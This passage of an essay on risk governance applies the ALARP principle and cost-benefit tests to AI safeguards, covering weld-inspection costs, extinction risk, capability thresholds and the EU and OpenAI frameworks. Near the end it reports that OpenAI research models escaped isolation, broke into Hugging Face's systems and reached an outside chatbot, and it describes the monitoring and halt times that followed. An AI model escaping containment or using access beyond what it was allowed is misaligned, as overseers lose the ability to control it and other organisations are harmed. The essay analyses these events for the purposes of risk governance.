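The model is cheaper for sound welds and more expensive for defective ones, because a missed defect can make the weld fail. In testing, it passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound, a miss rate of about 4.4% after allowing for the small sample. A failure from cracking costs about £49,000 on average, so the expected failure cost is about £2,150 per cracked weld.

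The model missed none of the 60 test welds with the defect called lack of penetration. The researchers' statistical method still assigns a 1 in 64 chance of a miss, which adds about £1,500 per weld. A third of the £4,502 therefore comes from an error the model did not make in testing. The allowance is sensible, but it shows how much the result can depend on an assumption when a failure is rare and expensive.

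If the three defects are equally common, the model with an inspector is the cheapest choice once more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. If 900 of 1,000 welds are sound, full inspection costs £500,000 and the model with an inspector costs about £391,000, so Di Francesco and colleagues would choose the model.

*Edwards* would probably lead to the opposite choice. In the combined method, the inspector checks only the welds the model flags, so about seven of the 100 defective welds stay in service. Checking every weld would cost about £290,000 more in inspection and repairs and prevent failures with an expected cost of about £180,000. The cost is 1.6 times the benefit, which is hardly a gross disproportion. With a disproportion factor of 2, the operator would have to keep inspectors checking every weld. Although the researchers define ALARP in terms of disproportion, their calculation uses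 the X + Y rule. Real inspectors also miss defects, and allowing for that would favour the model.

They also calculate how much further testing is worth. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's error rate would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible test result would change the choice of method. Many AI developers could use this calculation to identify which tests could change a decision.

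### Extinction and gross disproportion

Feakins and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own approach. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite. Multiplying infinite severity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no safeguard could cost too much, and a developer could never justify releasing the model.

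They reply that ALARP solves the problem, because the risk owner may decide that the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate and go ahead. This is circular, because judging a cost disproportionate to a risk already treats that risk as finite.

A finite value makes the comparison possible, but the required spending is still very large. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 in 1 million risk of extinction is worth $80 billion. If the limit on spending is 10 times the benefit, a developer would have to spend up to $800 billion to remove that one risk.

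The bands don't give a clear answer either. A yearly risk of 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable if each person faces it separately. HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, and says an event that kills 50 or more should happen less than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, extinction would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years, which no developer could demonstrate. The AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1% a month is about 100,000 times looser than 1 in 1 million a year. Because these limits differ so much, a regulator would have to choose one for extinction on its own merits.

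### Marginal and residual risk

ALARP applies to residual risk, but AI developers often judge marginal risk, the risk their model adds to a world that already contains similar tools. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Its conditions included announcing the change and staying more protective than the competitor. Koessler and colleagues' sample threshold also uses marginal risk, limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

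Small increases in risk can add up without any developer breaking a limit. Suppose each developer may raise the yearly chance of a major attack by less than one percentage point. If ten developers release models one after another, and each raises the chance by a further half point, it rises by five points in total although every developer stayed under the limit.

Still, marginal risk belongs in the cost comparison, which depends on how much risk a safeguard removes. If attackers can download an equally capable model for free, a filter on another company's model may remove very little risk, and even a modest cost could be grossly disproportionate. That argument doesn't work in the top band, where the test is total risk, not marginal risk. The Coal Board could not have defended an unsafe road by saying that its miners already used other unsafe roads.

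A fixed baseline prevents the drift. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so later releases can't make a new model look harmless by comparison. For cyberattacks, its lowest tier covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", a baseline that shifts because those resources improve every year. A safety case of the kind that Feakins and colleagues recommend would also help, because the developer would have to record the whole residual risk of its system and who accepted it.

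### Capability thresholds without a quantity of harm

Most developers use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, to decide when to add safeguards. OpenAI's top tier for cyberattacks, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Capability is easier to test than risk, but the thresholds don't measure expected harm. If the same tier meant ten expected deaths a year for one kind of misuse and 1,000 for another, a developer that protected equally against both would be spending its money badly.

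Feakins and colleagues find the same gap in definitions of catastrophe. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

Koessler and colleagues reply that developers should derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one successful biological attack in 1,000 years and expects 20 groups to try each year. Each attempt must then have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. The capability threshold is the point at which tests suggest that a model would raise the groups' chances above that figure.

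The method depends on the number of groups, and estimates of such numbers are poor. For one ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues gave a plausible range of 1 to 40 groups. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them, and that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. This is reasonable, but a developer that follows it can't tell whether a safeguard is grossly disproportionate, because that judgment depends on the risk estimate itself.

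### What the EU and OpenAI require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets the test for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Koessler and colleagues quote its requirement that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". Developers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The article does not mention cost, but it refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, which gives developers some room to argue that cost should count.

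Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by following a code of practice. Under the code, a company sets measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, adds a safety margin and does not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The Act requires the code's measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk. A company can therefore argue that a small risk justifies lighter measures, but the code has no test for rejecting a measure because it is expensive.

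OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the code. Under the framework, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, and assumes a model has crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. The framework does not list cost among the considerations.

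OpenAI gave a fuller account of its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains models to behave as intended, isolates them, blocks dangerous requests and monitors the models' behaviour. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI stops training or withholds the model. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

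OpenAI tightened these rules after a research model escaped its isolation in July and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 20 September another model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Staff can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, not counting the time they take to decide.

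*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring every fragment of text a model produces uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI made this new safeguard compulsory in the trial-and-error phase of training for its most capable models. Suppose a training run needs $1 billion of computing, and monitoring therefore costs $200 million. Under the X + Y rule, the monitoring is worth paying for if it prevents at least $200 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, OpenAI would have to pay for it even if it prevented only $20 million of expected harm.

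| Rule or proposal | When residual risk is acceptable | May cost count? |
|---|---|---|
| British ALARP | Further reduction would be grossly disproportionate | Yes, in the middle band, with extra weight on safety |
| Koessler and colleagues | Estimated risk is below a threshold | Left for regulators and companies to decide |
| Di Francesco and colleagues | Further reduction costs more than it saves | Yes, with equal weight |
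| AI Act, Article 9 | Somebody judges it acceptable | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | Within the company's own tiers, with a safety margin | Not a criterion |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's November 2026 statement | The model and its safeguards pass a review | Not a stated criterion |

Cost still affects the decision when the written test omits it. OpenAI chose monitoring that costs 20% over a stricter system that might cost 40%, so at some point it decided that it had done enough. It has not published a disproportion factor or an estimate of the harm avoided, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped too early or too late. The NRC complained of a similar gap when it proposed to drop ALARA.

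*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue certain training runs. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI safety cases begin too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

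The burden of proof also differs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The Coal Board, by contrast, had to justify its decision to a court.
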